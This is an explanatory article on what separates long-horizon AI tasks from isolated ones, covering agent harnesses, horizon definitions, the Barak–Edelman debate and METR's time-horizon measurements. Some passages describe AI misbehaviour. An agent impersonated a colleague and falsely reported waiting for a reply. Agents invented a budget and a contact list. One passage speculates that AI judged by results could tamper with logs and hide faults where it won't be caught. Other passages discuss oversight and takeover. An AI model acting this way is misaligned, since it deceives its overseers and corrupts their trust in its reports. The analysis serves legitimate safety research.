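# What distinguishes long-horizon planning tasks from isolated tasks for AI systems

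## Horizons, plans and isolated tasks

In AI research, a long-horizon task is one in which many decisions affect a single outcome, such as running a shop for a year or finding and fixing a bug in a large codebase. An isolated task, such as summarising a letter, comes with everything needed to complete it and is judged by its output, without regard to what came before or what comes after.

People often claim that AI systems are good at isolated tasks but cannot plan or pursue a strategy, meaning a course of action whose early steps make sense only because of later results. Whether this is true depends on what counts as a task and as planning, and researchers disagree about how to separate the two.

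### Organising a conference

Suppose a scientific society wants to hold an international conference. Corpas, Gehlenborg and colleagues (2008), in *Ten Simple Rules for Organizing a Scientific Meeting*, advise starting nine months to more than a year ahead. The organizers have to pick a date well away from rival meetings, estimate attendance, rent rooms, approach sponsors, invite keynote speakers and set a registration fee. These tasks depend on one another. Costs rise with venue capacity, so the attendance estimate affects the budget, which in turn affects the fee. Famous speakers attract more people and cost more.

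A step is one decision and the action that carries it out, such as emailing a venue for a quote. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. For the conference, planning includes settling on attendance first, then the venue, then the fee, while execution includes signing the lease and typing the fee into the registration form. An error in either can make the conference fail even if the other is flawless, for example if the deposit goes to the wrong account or the plan puts the conference in the same week as its larger rival.

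A policy is a rule for choosing the next action based on the current situation. "If a speaker cancels, invite the next name on the reserve list" is a policy. Whoever follows it needs to know that a speaker has cancelled but does not need to think further ahead.

Conference organisers rarely start from nothing. *A Good Practice Guide for Organizing the Scientific Program of International Conferences* (Aljazeeri, Lorens and colleagues, 2023) provides a checklist of thirteen items, each with a description and the group responsible. The organising committee sets the date, the secretaries build the data sheet that tracks speakers, and the subcommittees evaluate submissions. The checklist is an execution template, a stored procedure that fixes the steps in advance and leaves details to fill in. Some items leave much more to fill in than others. "Set a date" is close to a single decision, while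 "Build the preliminary program" covers choosing the main topics, dividing them up and inviting the speakers, which could take months for a large meeting. The last item is refinement during the conference, because speakers drop out and organisers can't know in advance which ones will.

The organisers also have to wait until the event, when people turn up or don't, to find out whether they chose well. Corpas and colleagues place the feedback questionnaire at the end of the event, so the answers can only help with the next one. Such a delayed result is hard to learn from, because any of the decisions made over the year could have contributed to it.

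Translating one page of the programme, by contrast, is an isolated task. The organisers send the translator the page and a glossary of session titles. Anyone fluent in both languages can check the translation the same afternoon, and its quality doesn't depend on how many people attend. Without the glossary, the translator would have to find out how the other pages translate "round table", and the task would no longer be isolated, even though the page would be the same length.

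### From language model to agent

A language model on its own takes a request and any accompanying text, writes a reply and stops. That is enough to translate a page, but to organise anything, the model needs other software around it, which engineers call a harness.

*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model and the harness work together. The harness assembles a text from the task, the latest observations and any notes on earlier work, and passes it to the model. The model proposes an action, such as sending an email. The harness carries out the action in a workspace of files, applications and records, then adds the results to the text for the next round. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which explains the harness of the company's software agents, describes this loop as the core of every AI agent.

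Researchers use the word "agent" in different ways. Xu and colleagues use it for the model and the harness together. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses it for the model and its prompting, and treats the harness separately because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. When an AI system reportedly fails at a long task, the cause may therefore be a fault in the harness, such as a lost note or a missing retry, rather than the model.

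Agents also differ in when they plan. Some write out a whole plan before acting, and others choose one step, look at the result and choose the next. Chen and colleagues argue that planning first works in predictable surroundings, and that uncertainty favours planning along the way. The evidence for this is limited. In one study they survey, on data-handling tasks that involved software tools, agents that planned the whole task and replanned only when needed were as accurate as step-by-step agents and used a half to a third as many tokens (the short pieces of text that models process).

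Training brings the policy back in. In machine learning a policy gives a probability for each possible next action. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, write it as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t}, c_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at turn $t$, $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters, $o_{\le t}$ is everything observed so far, and $c_t$ is any instructions or memory from outside the model. Reinforcement learning adjusts $\theta$ to make actions that led to high scores more likely. In long tasks, there is often only one score, given when the run is complete, and every intermediate turn earns zero.

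One widely used method has the model attempt the same task several times, subtracts the group's average score from each run's score and divides by the spread. Say three of eight attempts succeed, scoring 1, and five fail, scoring 0. The average is 0.375 and the spread about 0.48, so each success gets roughly +1.3 and each failure roughly −0.8. The method then applies that one number to every turn of the run, so it reinforces the blunders in a successful run as much as the good moves. This tends to average out over many runs, but the noise gets worse as runs get longer. Zheng and colleagues derive, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the estimated adjustment grows nearly in proportion to the number of turns. Chen and colleagues find the same problem in evaluation, where a single pass or fail becomes less informative as the horizon grows.

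### Steps required, steps taken and text held

Writers on agents use "long" to mean several different things. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions needed to complete it. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) define the intrinsic horizon more exactly, as the smallest number of effective actions with which an optimal policy could finish the task. Finding and buying wireless headphones online for under $200 has an intrinsic horizon of eight, from the search to the checkout. A simple task still has a short intrinsic horizon even if an agent takes fifty actions on it because it keeps failing at the same sub-task.

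The number of actions a particular run takes is its realised horizon, and errors inflate it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. Zheng and colleagues blanked out 15 cells in a Sudoku puzzle and let each valid action fill at most one, so the required horizon, the fewest turns in which any agent could succeed, was 15. An agent trained by the group comparison described above used all 45 turns it was allowed. Another averaged 15.41 turns after training with Zheng and colleagues' own method, which scores random variations of the whole model instead of crediting single turns.

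*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes a similar case from command-line work. On one task, a model trained with a shorter horizon succeeded in five of eight attempts and took 13.0 rounds per run, while a model trained with a longer horizon succeeded in three of eight and took 23.1. On a neighbouring task, the longer-horizon model often had a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw, and either corrected it repeatedly or broke the script.

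Statistics from run logs are hard to interpret as facts about tasks. The runs in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks built to be long, averaged 239 rounds, 9.8 million tokens and 88.9 minutes. But the average model passed only 6.4% of the tasks, so those figures mostly describe failed attempts, not how many steps the tasks need.

The required horizon is also hard to measure. In Sudoku one can count the blanks, but nobody has an optimal policy for organising a conference, and the count could range from thirteen to thousands depending on whether a step is an item on the checklist or an email. Wang, Wen and colleagues doubt that any single count can define a long task. They discuss a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question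 to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run took 98 actions and 22 minutes, but the agent made only two changes to anything outside itself, and those two were what mattered. The researchers' own definition calls a task long-horizon if the result really depends on what the agent carries over from one interaction to the next, which means remembering where things stand, keeping track of what depends on what, and recovering from mistakes.

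Delay can vary independently of both. Xu and colleagues point out that a very long run may be over as soon as the agent submits its result, whereas keeping a service within its limits for a quarter might take one short run a week, with the responsibility lasting the whole quarter.

Finally, context length is a property of the model. It is the size of the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Chen and colleagues treat it as logically independent of the task's horizon and of whether the system keeps information between sessions. A harness can carry a long task through a small window by discarding or condensing earlier text. In *Agent Harness Design*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes one such technique, called "compaction", in which the model summarises its past context and continues from the summary. Another Anthropic article describes a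 full reset, in which a fresh window starts from a handoff note. Both methods may lose information, and the note has to contain enough for the work to continue. Bigger windows postpone the problem, but *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) observes that the whole task can always be longer than the window.

Long runs also fail for reasons other than running out of context. In *AgentLongBench* (2026), accuracy dropped sharply as runs grew longer, and context length alone did not explain the failures. Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a run's length from the effect of earlier mistakes. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total. They also altered the record of earlier turns. When every earlier answer in the record was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, which shows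 the effect of length alone. When they inserted wrong answers in the same format, accuracy fell further. Models trained to reason before answering did not show this further drop.

### Why the line matters

The running-total task involves no planning, because the experimenters supply the plan one word at a time. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by the 15th turn, the best of them, answering without intermediate reasoning, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. This result is therefore not evidence that the model could not plan.

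Sinha and colleagues think Shojaee and colleagues made this mistake when they took reasoning models' failure on lengthened puzzles as evidence of a limit to the models' reasoning. Sinha and colleagues reply that the models followed the correct procedure for many steps before going wrong, so they had the plan and made errors carrying it out. But a model could also start correctly with only part of a plan. Still, the reply makes the dispute about what the models failed at rather than whether they failed.

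Failures are harder to diagnose outside the laboratory. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how a group of AI agents set out in mid-2025 to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. One agent, OpenAI's o3, began the search for a venue with a budget that did not exist. Another had started negotiating for a room before it emerged that the room cost $7,500. By day 20 the human supervisors had asked the agents to give up the search and pick a park. Later the agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had mentioned but nobody had made. The agents did produce the slides, the website and the sign-up form, and 23 people came to the event.

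AI Digest thinks the agents generally had good ideas but executed them unevenly. One could also argue that they planned badly, since they looked for a venue before checking that they had any money, or that the plan was fine but a false fact in their shared notes spoiled it. Those models are old now, and the episode is weak evidence about current ones. The ambiguity remains, however, and it matters for forecasts because a better harness might fix bad notes without improving planning.

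Writers have distinguished long-horizon tasks from isolated ones in four ways. In an essay, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman call a task isolated when people can judge its product on its own. A second criterion is how long a skilled person would need, which is the basis of the "time horizon" that the evaluation organisation METR estimates for AI models. A third treats a long task as a chain of short ones and is based on the number that must all go right. Under the fourth, a task involves planning when early choices change the value of later ones. All four can classify the conference and the translated page, but cases such as a drive across town or a novel are harder.

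## The view that an isolated task is one whose product can be judged alone

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (November 2022), Barak and Edelman argued that AI's advantage over people will be large in work that ends in a product and much smaller in strategy. They were responding to the fear that AI systems with goals of their own could take control from humanity. For that to happen, they reasoned, systems with long-term goals would have to outdo people helped by AI without such goals.

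Barak and Edelman's argument depends on distinguishing short-term tasks from long-term strategies. A short-term task yields a product that others can evaluate on its own merits. A long-term strategy is meant to bring benefits later, and nobody can assess it with confidence until someone has carried it out. Here, "short-term" means roughly "isolated" rather than "quick". They count designing a bridge as short-term, even though it can take years.

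The essay presents a position Barak and Edelman held in 2022, which may not be what either of them thinks today. Barak has written about AI safety many times since, and he now works on OpenAI's alignment team in addition to being a professor at Harvard.

### How the line sorts jobs and goals

Software developers, architects, engineers and artists have short-term jobs because they produce something others can examine, while leaders of companies and countries have long-term ones. Barak and Edelman sort individual goals in the same way. Their short-term goals include writing software to a set of requirements, winning a game of chess, and choosing stocks today to maximise next week's return. They also include continuous tasks, such as driving a car. Their long-term goals include maximising a company's market value over the next decade and a country's GDP over the next generation.

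A bridge fits this view, according to Barak and Edelman, even though it succeeds only if it is still standing decades later. Engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it, using standard measures of how much load it will bear. So a product can count as short-term even when its success lies far in the future, as long as people have a trusted proxy for that success. Boards of directors have no such proxy for a ten-year company strategy. The line between short-term and long-term tasks therefore depends partly on what people know, and a bridge design was more like a strategy before anyone could calculate loads.

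The stocks are short-term for a different reason. Nobody can tell today whether the choice was good, but everyone will know in a week.

Barak and Edelman also describe long-term goals by scale, calling a goal long-term if its horizon is similar to that of taking over the world in time, complexity and number of agents involved. This test usually gives the same answer as asking whether people can judge the product, but not always. A hostage negotiation may last one afternoon and involve five people, but nobody can say whether the negotiator's approach is right until it has worked or failed.

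Whether a task is isolated depends on where it begins and ends. Barak and Edelman count a whole chess game as short-term, since the players know the result within hours. But their example of a strategy that nobody could explain briefly also comes from chess. A computer gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and to every reply after that. Nobody can judge the sacrifice without looking at what follows, so the move is not an isolated task, even though the whole game is.

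### Prediction and distance

The case against AI strategists starts from prediction errors, which grow the further ahead people try to predict, until a sophisticated model does no better than a rule of thumb. Barak and Edelman's main example is weather forecasting, where heavy computation improves forecasts for days to weeks ahead but has little advantage over simpler methods beyond that.

The textbook mathematics of chaos shows why more skill buys so little. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state of a system with an error of $\delta_0$, the error grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every $\tau$ days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches $\Delta$. The forecast is then good for

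$$T = \tau \ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

days. Measuring ten times more precisely adds $\tau \ln 10$ to this, or about $2.3\tau$. If $\tau$ is two days, the forecaster gains less than five days, and the next tenfold improvement brings only the same again. Barak and Edelman don't claim that economies and companies are chaotic in the strict sense, but they think such systems are similarly sensitive to small differences at the start.

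Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be much more useful than an AI chief executive. They imagine two competing firms, one run by a human with AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The human can follow the reasoning and then check whether market share grows. An AI chief executive might instead choose a strategy that has no short explanation and pays off only if the firm sticks with it to the end, so the board would have to trust it blindly. Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work in practice, and they doubt that a sensible board would accept one.

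In the comments under the essay, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that it misapplies chaos theory. The theory describes systems that stay within bounds and settle into a stable statistical pattern. Wealth and technology have kept growing over long periods and haven't settled, which leaves room for a better planner to pull ahead. Barak replies that such trends are the predictable part of the future, and that a fairly simple rule captures them best. He says the rest is noise in the long run, and complicated rules are more sensitive to it than simple ones. Kosoy finds this too loose and points out that processes run at many speeds at once, so a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to what to do now.

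Barak's reply is more convincing about forecasting than about acting. A simple rule may be enough to predict that the economy will grow, but it doesn't tell a company how to get a larger share of the growth. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, even though weather is chaotic, if they adjust their actions each day as the uncertainty grows. Someone who can keep adjusting needs only short-term forecasts, which are where Barak and Edelman expect AI to do best.

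Barak and Edelman suggest that the best possible performance at long range takes only limited skill, because rules of thumb work as well as anything. AI Impacts also disputes this claim, because finding good rules of thumb and knowing when to use them is itself hard. The benefit of each additional bit of intelligence does fall at longer range, so the gap between a very capable planner and an ordinary one shrinks but doesn't close. A small gap may be enough to win a contest. Another commenter notes that an army able to forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy could have a major advantage.

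Barak and Edelman also cite tests that the Swedish army gave to men on entry, matched to the men's later jobs. Doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, economists about 1, and lawyers and judges about 0.9. Members of parliament had scored 0.7 and mayors 0.6. Chief executives ranged from 0.4 in firms with 10 to 24 employees to 0.85 in firms with at least 250. Those at the largest firms earned about three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

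This is weak evidence. The chief executives of the largest firms scored almost the same as the lawyers, and chief executives' scores rise with the size of the firm, as one would expect if intelligence helped. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who previously worked at OpenAI, thinks one can conclude little from the numbers, because experience and other abilities also matter and boards don't choose perfectly. Several commenters point out that boards select for more than one trait. If a board insists on someone in the top 1% for charisma, it rules out 99% of the population, including most of the cleverest people. The person it chooses will usually be less intelligent than if it had selected for intelligence alone, even if every extra point of intelligence makes a better chief executive.

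Edelman conceded that this might be the weakest point in the essay. He added that even if cleverer chief executives do better, help from short-term AI might make up the whole difference.

### Progress that people can measure

Barak gives a more precise test in a reply to Kosoy under Barak and Edelman's essay. A strategy is purely long-term if it can't be explained by progress on any combination of the measures that people can observe in the short term and that may be correlated with long-term success.

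Selling at a loss is not purely long-term, because market share rises while profit falls. A change to Amazon's software is not purely long-term either if an engineer justifies it by saying it will make the site respond faster. Barak contrasts this with a justification that offers nothing to measure until the end, in which an engineer says that competitors will respond to the change in a certain way, Amazon will respond to that, and so on until Amazon dominates the market.

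Barak's test gives a different answer from the original definition in some ordinary cases. Nobody can say with confidence that a scientific society has planned its conference well until people turn up, so the plan is long-term by the original definition. But the organisers can count sponsors, accepted invitations and registrations along the way, and progress on these measures explains most of what they do, so the plan is not purely long-term by Barak's test.

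Purely long-term strategies may then be very rare, and Barak seems to think so. He argues that because the world is unpredictable, companies should make measurable progress at each stage instead of relying on intricate sequences of moves. If successful companies are run that way, an AI could be bad at purely long-term strategy and still be very good at running a company. To show that AI would have little advantage as a chief executive, one would have to show that it is no better than people at choosing which measures to improve and how. Barak and Edelman say that a great chief executive's instinct is often about which measures matter most, but they give no strong reason to think AI would be poor at judging this.

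The test also depends on which measures are allowed. A chess program can score each position by estimating the chance of winning. If that score counts as a short-term measure, the queen sacrifice improves it at once and is no longer purely long-term. The same would be true of any strategy that came with a forecast of its own success. Barak avoids this by asking for measures that are simple and that people can interpret, so the distinction between short-term and long-term depends partly on what people can understand.

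Sam Marks, another commenter, makes an objection centred on a forecast of success. He separates long-term goals, long-term planning and long-term capabilities (the ability to bring about a particular result far in the future). A system could plan well without having a long-term goal, or have one without being able to reach it.

Marks then describes an agent that writes a plan to maximise a company's long-term profit, carries out the first step, and repeats. Each of its goals is short-term. Developers could train it to write good plans by having it imitate human experts' plans, without waiting years to see whether the plans worked. Yet from outside it would look like an agent pursuing long-term profit, and Marks wonders whether people work in much the same way. Edelman asked why Marks called the agent's goals short-term. Once he understood that its reward came from predicted rather than actual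 results, he called it an interesting middle ground, though he still thought it closer to a long-term agent.

Christiano goes further and suspects that most planning is short-horizon thinking applied to questions about the distant future. An analyst, for example, may need only an afternoon to work out what a competitor will do next year. He leaves open whether some mental work, such as coming to understand a field deeply, takes longer.

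If Marks and Christiano are right, a system that produces only short-term products could still pursue a strategy, because a plan is also a product. One commenter made this point more crudely by having GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, write a long-term strategy for the United States, which proposed tax cuts. The commenter concluded that strategies are no harder to write than to-do lists and that the better question is whether AI can take over a particular job. Barak replied that he had claimed only that AI's greatest advantage won't be in setting strategies, not that AI can't set them. He could imagine a future AI ten times better than he was at proving theorems, but was not at all sure it would be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president.

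GPT-2's tax plan barely weakens the original definition, which concerns whether people can tell a good strategy from a bad one. People can partly judge a strategy by reading it. A colleague reading a conference plan will notice that it clashes with a rival meeting, but can't tell how many people will come. The experts Marks's agent would have to learn from couldn't tell either.

### Whether the judge is good enough

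Christiano's main objection is about how people would judge the products. Suppose a business trains an AI to write code. Its staff could read the code, ask the AI to explain its decisions, and evaluate the work without running it. Or they could run the code, monitor the computing resources it uses, and see what users say in the first hour. Christiano expects businesses to feel pressure to judge by results, because running an engineer's code is a very good way to evaluate it. He thinks running the code becomes more important as the engineer becomes more skilled than the people checking it.

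Judging by results rewards good code, but it also rewards code that hides faults, tampers with logs or fakes user reports. Christiano made a wild guess of 40% that this would become a significant problem if developers kept to roughly the techniques of the time. Suppose the business discovers the tampering months later and trains the AI not to do it. The AI may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to tamper only in ways that people wouldn't later catch. In the second case, the AI would have to care about events long after it had handed over the code, so training on isolated tasks would have produced a long-term goal.

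Barak and Edelman expect training to have the opposite effect. They imagine an AI that writes software and the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low score, and collect easy high scores later. They think it won't, because its training rewards each task separately and so gives it no reason to do worse on one task to gain on another. This seems right as long as the score for each task is final. In Christiano's case it isn't, because the business revises the score when it learns more.

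Barak answers Christiano by proposing to divide the work among several AIs. One would propose a feature and name the measure it should improve, another would write the code, and others would test it, release it and evaluate the release. Each would have its own objective, with the tester rewarded for finding bugs and the coder for leaving none. Christiano agrees that companies will probably do something like this. But he compares it to building Amazon with senior engineers who care only about looking good today, supervised by people who know nothing about software or logistics. He thinks it might work, depending on how large the gap in expertise is. Barak himself warns that if one system learns to imitate human judgement and another optimises hard against it, the second will tend to find the cases where the imitation is wrong.

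Whether a task is isolated depends on the judge as well as the task. Most people can't evaluate a short program, but an experienced programmer can do so easily. If AI systems produce work that no person can evaluate by inspection, people will have to wait to see its results, which is how Barak and Edelman describe judging a strategy. On the podcast AXRP (2025), David Lindner describes a method meant to limit AI agents to strategies that people can understand and oversee. It restricts the agents' ability to plan ahead and trains them "myopically".

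Dividing the work among short-term AI systems can still produce a long-term planner. One commenter estimates that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, could read about 1,000 pages of reports a day if he did nothing else, while an AI could take in tens of millions of times as much of the company's data. If short-term systems analyse that data and a human reads their summaries, the human misses most of what they found. If their findings settle what to do, the systems are together doing the company's long-term planning, and the human no longer decides anything.

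Barak's closest reply is to someone else, who had asked how easily a human with an AI adviser turns into an AI with a human attached. He says that chief executives are usually not the cleverest people in their companies, and that this doesn't make them accessories to their cleverest engineers. That's true, but a chief executive can usually question an engineer's advice and have someone else check it, so the comparison holds only while people can still do the same with AI systems. Barak also thinks that people choose leaders largely for being on their side, so an AI would have to be much better than a human to win the position. That preference could keep a human in charge of the company however capable AI becomes, so whether a human is in charge is a weak guide to AI's capability.

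Another commenter asked Barak whether he was forecasting that AIs in, say, 2026 couldn't work on their own for long periods. He answered that an AI that did so would consist of pieces that each make progress people can interpret. For example, a self-driving car would cross the United States by getting from one point to the next, and its developers would not train it by repeatedly sending it out and rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles.

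This has held up only partly as a description of training. Developers now often train agents on long tasks with a single score at the end of the run, as Zheng and colleagues describe. But a program or a person can usually check the result of such a run immediately, so most of this training still counts as short-term under Barak and Edelman's distinction.

### Proofs that took decades to find

The AI mathematics of 2026 is a good test of this view, because a proof can be extremely hard to find and still be judged alone. In November 2026 a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, settled a question about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside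 trivial cases. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, describes how an internal model found an operator that does not. The paper is five pages long. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A result can be much harder to find than to check. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, from July 2026, the mathematician Terence Tao discussed another AI result, a counterexample to a conjecture about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses. He noted that it is extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force. To verify it, a reader has to compute one determinant and confirm that two different inputs give the same output.

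Proving these theorems is an isolated task by Barak and Edelman's definition, however long people had worked on them. The results fit the essay well, since proving theorems was Barak's example of where AI might far surpass him. A mathematician working on a hard problem may have to choose which intermediate result to try first, and to spend months on one that is useless except as a step towards another, but someone can check the finished proof without knowing any of this. AI's success at isolated tasks is therefore no evidence that it can't plan. The proofs don't settle that it can, either, because a reader can't tell from a finished proof whether its discoverer followed a plan or tried many things.

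A reader of the essay objected in 2022 that science should count as long-term work. The mathematician Richard Hamilton had outlined a possible proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, but the outline's usefulness was far from obvious until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof. The same reader argued that good software engineers need a long-term plan early on to get a program's structure right, whereas many companies plan only as far as the next quarter and many politicians only as far as the next election.

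The objection is right about the work, but it doesn't refute the definition. Perelman's proof was a product that others could check, while Hamilton's programme was closer to a strategy, since nobody could assess it with confidence until someone had carried it out. The same division exists in software, where a program can pass all its tests today and turn out two years later to be very hard to change. Barak and Edelman mistakenly sort whole occupations, when most skilled jobs include both kinds of work.

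The results on the Riemann hypothesis, invariant subspaces and the Jacobian conjecture answer questions that people had posed long before. They are much weaker evidence that AI can choose a research programme whose value will only become clear years later. But Hamilton's programme was hard to judge partly because it took so long to complete. If an AI can get from an outline to a proof in days, mathematicians can judge the outline by waiting for the result, as Barak and Edelman's investor does with next week's stocks.

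## The view that human working time measures the horizon

Barak and Edelman's definition doesn't depend on how long a task lasts, so a bridge project that takes engineers years can count as short-term. On a second view, an AI has a longer horizon if it can complete tasks that take skilled people longer.

Two earlier ideas resemble this one. The first comes from Elliott Jaques, a Canadian psychoanalyst who studied a London engineering firm in the 1950s and wanted to compare jobs as different as machinist and managing director. He ranked them by their "time span of discretion", roughly the longest time someone in the job must rely on their own judgement before a superior can tell whether they used it well. It might be a day for a machinist and twenty years for the head of a very large company. Jaques reported that people whose jobs had the same time span tended to name similar pay as fair.

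Jaques counted waiting time as well as working time. If a director spends an afternoon on a decision that takes five years to prove right or wrong, Jaques's measure includes the five years. It is therefore closer to Barak and Edelman's question of how soon anyone can judge a result.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, switched to working time in 2023 with the term "t-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). A system is a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. A one-second AGI would have to beat experts at recognising objects at a glance, and a one-month AGI at carrying out medium-term plans such as founding a start-up. Nobody can test a system on most cognitive tasks, so METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, settled for a much narrower range that it could measure.

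### From stopwatch to curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's measure, the 50% time horizon. This is how long humans take to do the tasks that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that scores the answer. It then pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people have about five years' experience on average. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one engineer an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*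 that each task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

The AI then attempts each task six times inside a harness, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs where the AI got the score without doing what the task asked, and rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If $p(t)$ is the AI's success rate on tasks that take people time $t$, the curve is

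$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. On the right, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ is how much the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles.

Suppose an AI has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. A one-hour task is two halvings below 4 hours, so the log-odds are 1.2 and the AI should succeed about 77% of the time. On a 16-hour task, two doublings above, it should succeed about 23% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3 halvings, which puts the 80% horizon at about 48 minutes. METR (2026) has a general formula for any success rate $q$, which in these units is

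$$t_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{\ln 2/\beta}$$

The hours in a 4-hour horizon measure the human labour an AI could replace at the stated success rate. People often take the figure to mean that the AI can work alone for 4 hours, a misreading that Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, corrected in a January 2026 note for METR. The AI is usually much faster than a person on tasks it completes.

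### One long task or many short ones

Besides measuring working time, METR requires each task to be a coherent unit that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. Without this requirement, an AI could reach any horizon by repeating the same small job. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Finding a few facts in ten million words of text doesn't count as long either, because many people could search different parts at once. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

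The rule gives sensible results for the conference work. Translating a sixty-page programme for the society is a short job, because sixty translators with a glossary could finish it in the time one takes to translate a page. Organising the conference is a long job, because sixty people couldn't do it in a sixtieth of the time when many decisions have to wait for other decisions.

The rule is meant to bring planning into METR's measure, but it tests whether the work has to happen in order. Knitting a sleeve from a pattern takes hours, and two knitters can't work on different rows at once because each row is attached to the one before. Yet the knitter doesn't have to plan, because the pattern specifies every stitch. Even debugging may need more memory than foresight, since someone who fixes each fault as it appears and keeps good notes may finish without ever considering what a fix will lead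 to.

The word "trivially" also obscures some of the planning. Once a good architect has divided a large program into parts with clear boundaries, many programmers can write the parts independently, and each part becomes a short task. But much of the difficulty of the original long task lay in finding that division. An AI that is given the parts has a much easier job than one that is given the whole program, although the total human working time may be about the same.

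### From one hour to sixteen

When the study came out in March 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of about an hour. The horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number estimated to take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It re-estimated 14 models. These are some of the 50% horizons that METR reported, in minutes, with confidence intervals in brackets:

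| Model | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimated horizons of older models fell and those of newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. Much of the apparent speed of progress therefore depends on which tasks METR includes, although both versions show exponential growth.

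By early 2026 the leading models were nearing the top of the range that METR's tasks could reliably measure. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, at 12 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

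METR released its next update on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities have become harder to measure as well. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities were still growing exponentially. The article gives the doubling time in the earlier plot as four months, which fits the trend since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1 rather than the seven months in the 2025 study.

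Others have tried to estimate the horizon for the months between METR's measurements. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's index of model capability to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks that take humans 30 to 40 hours. Naam rejects such extrapolations in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, because company data on real research work point to far shorter tasks.

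### How much the hours can bear

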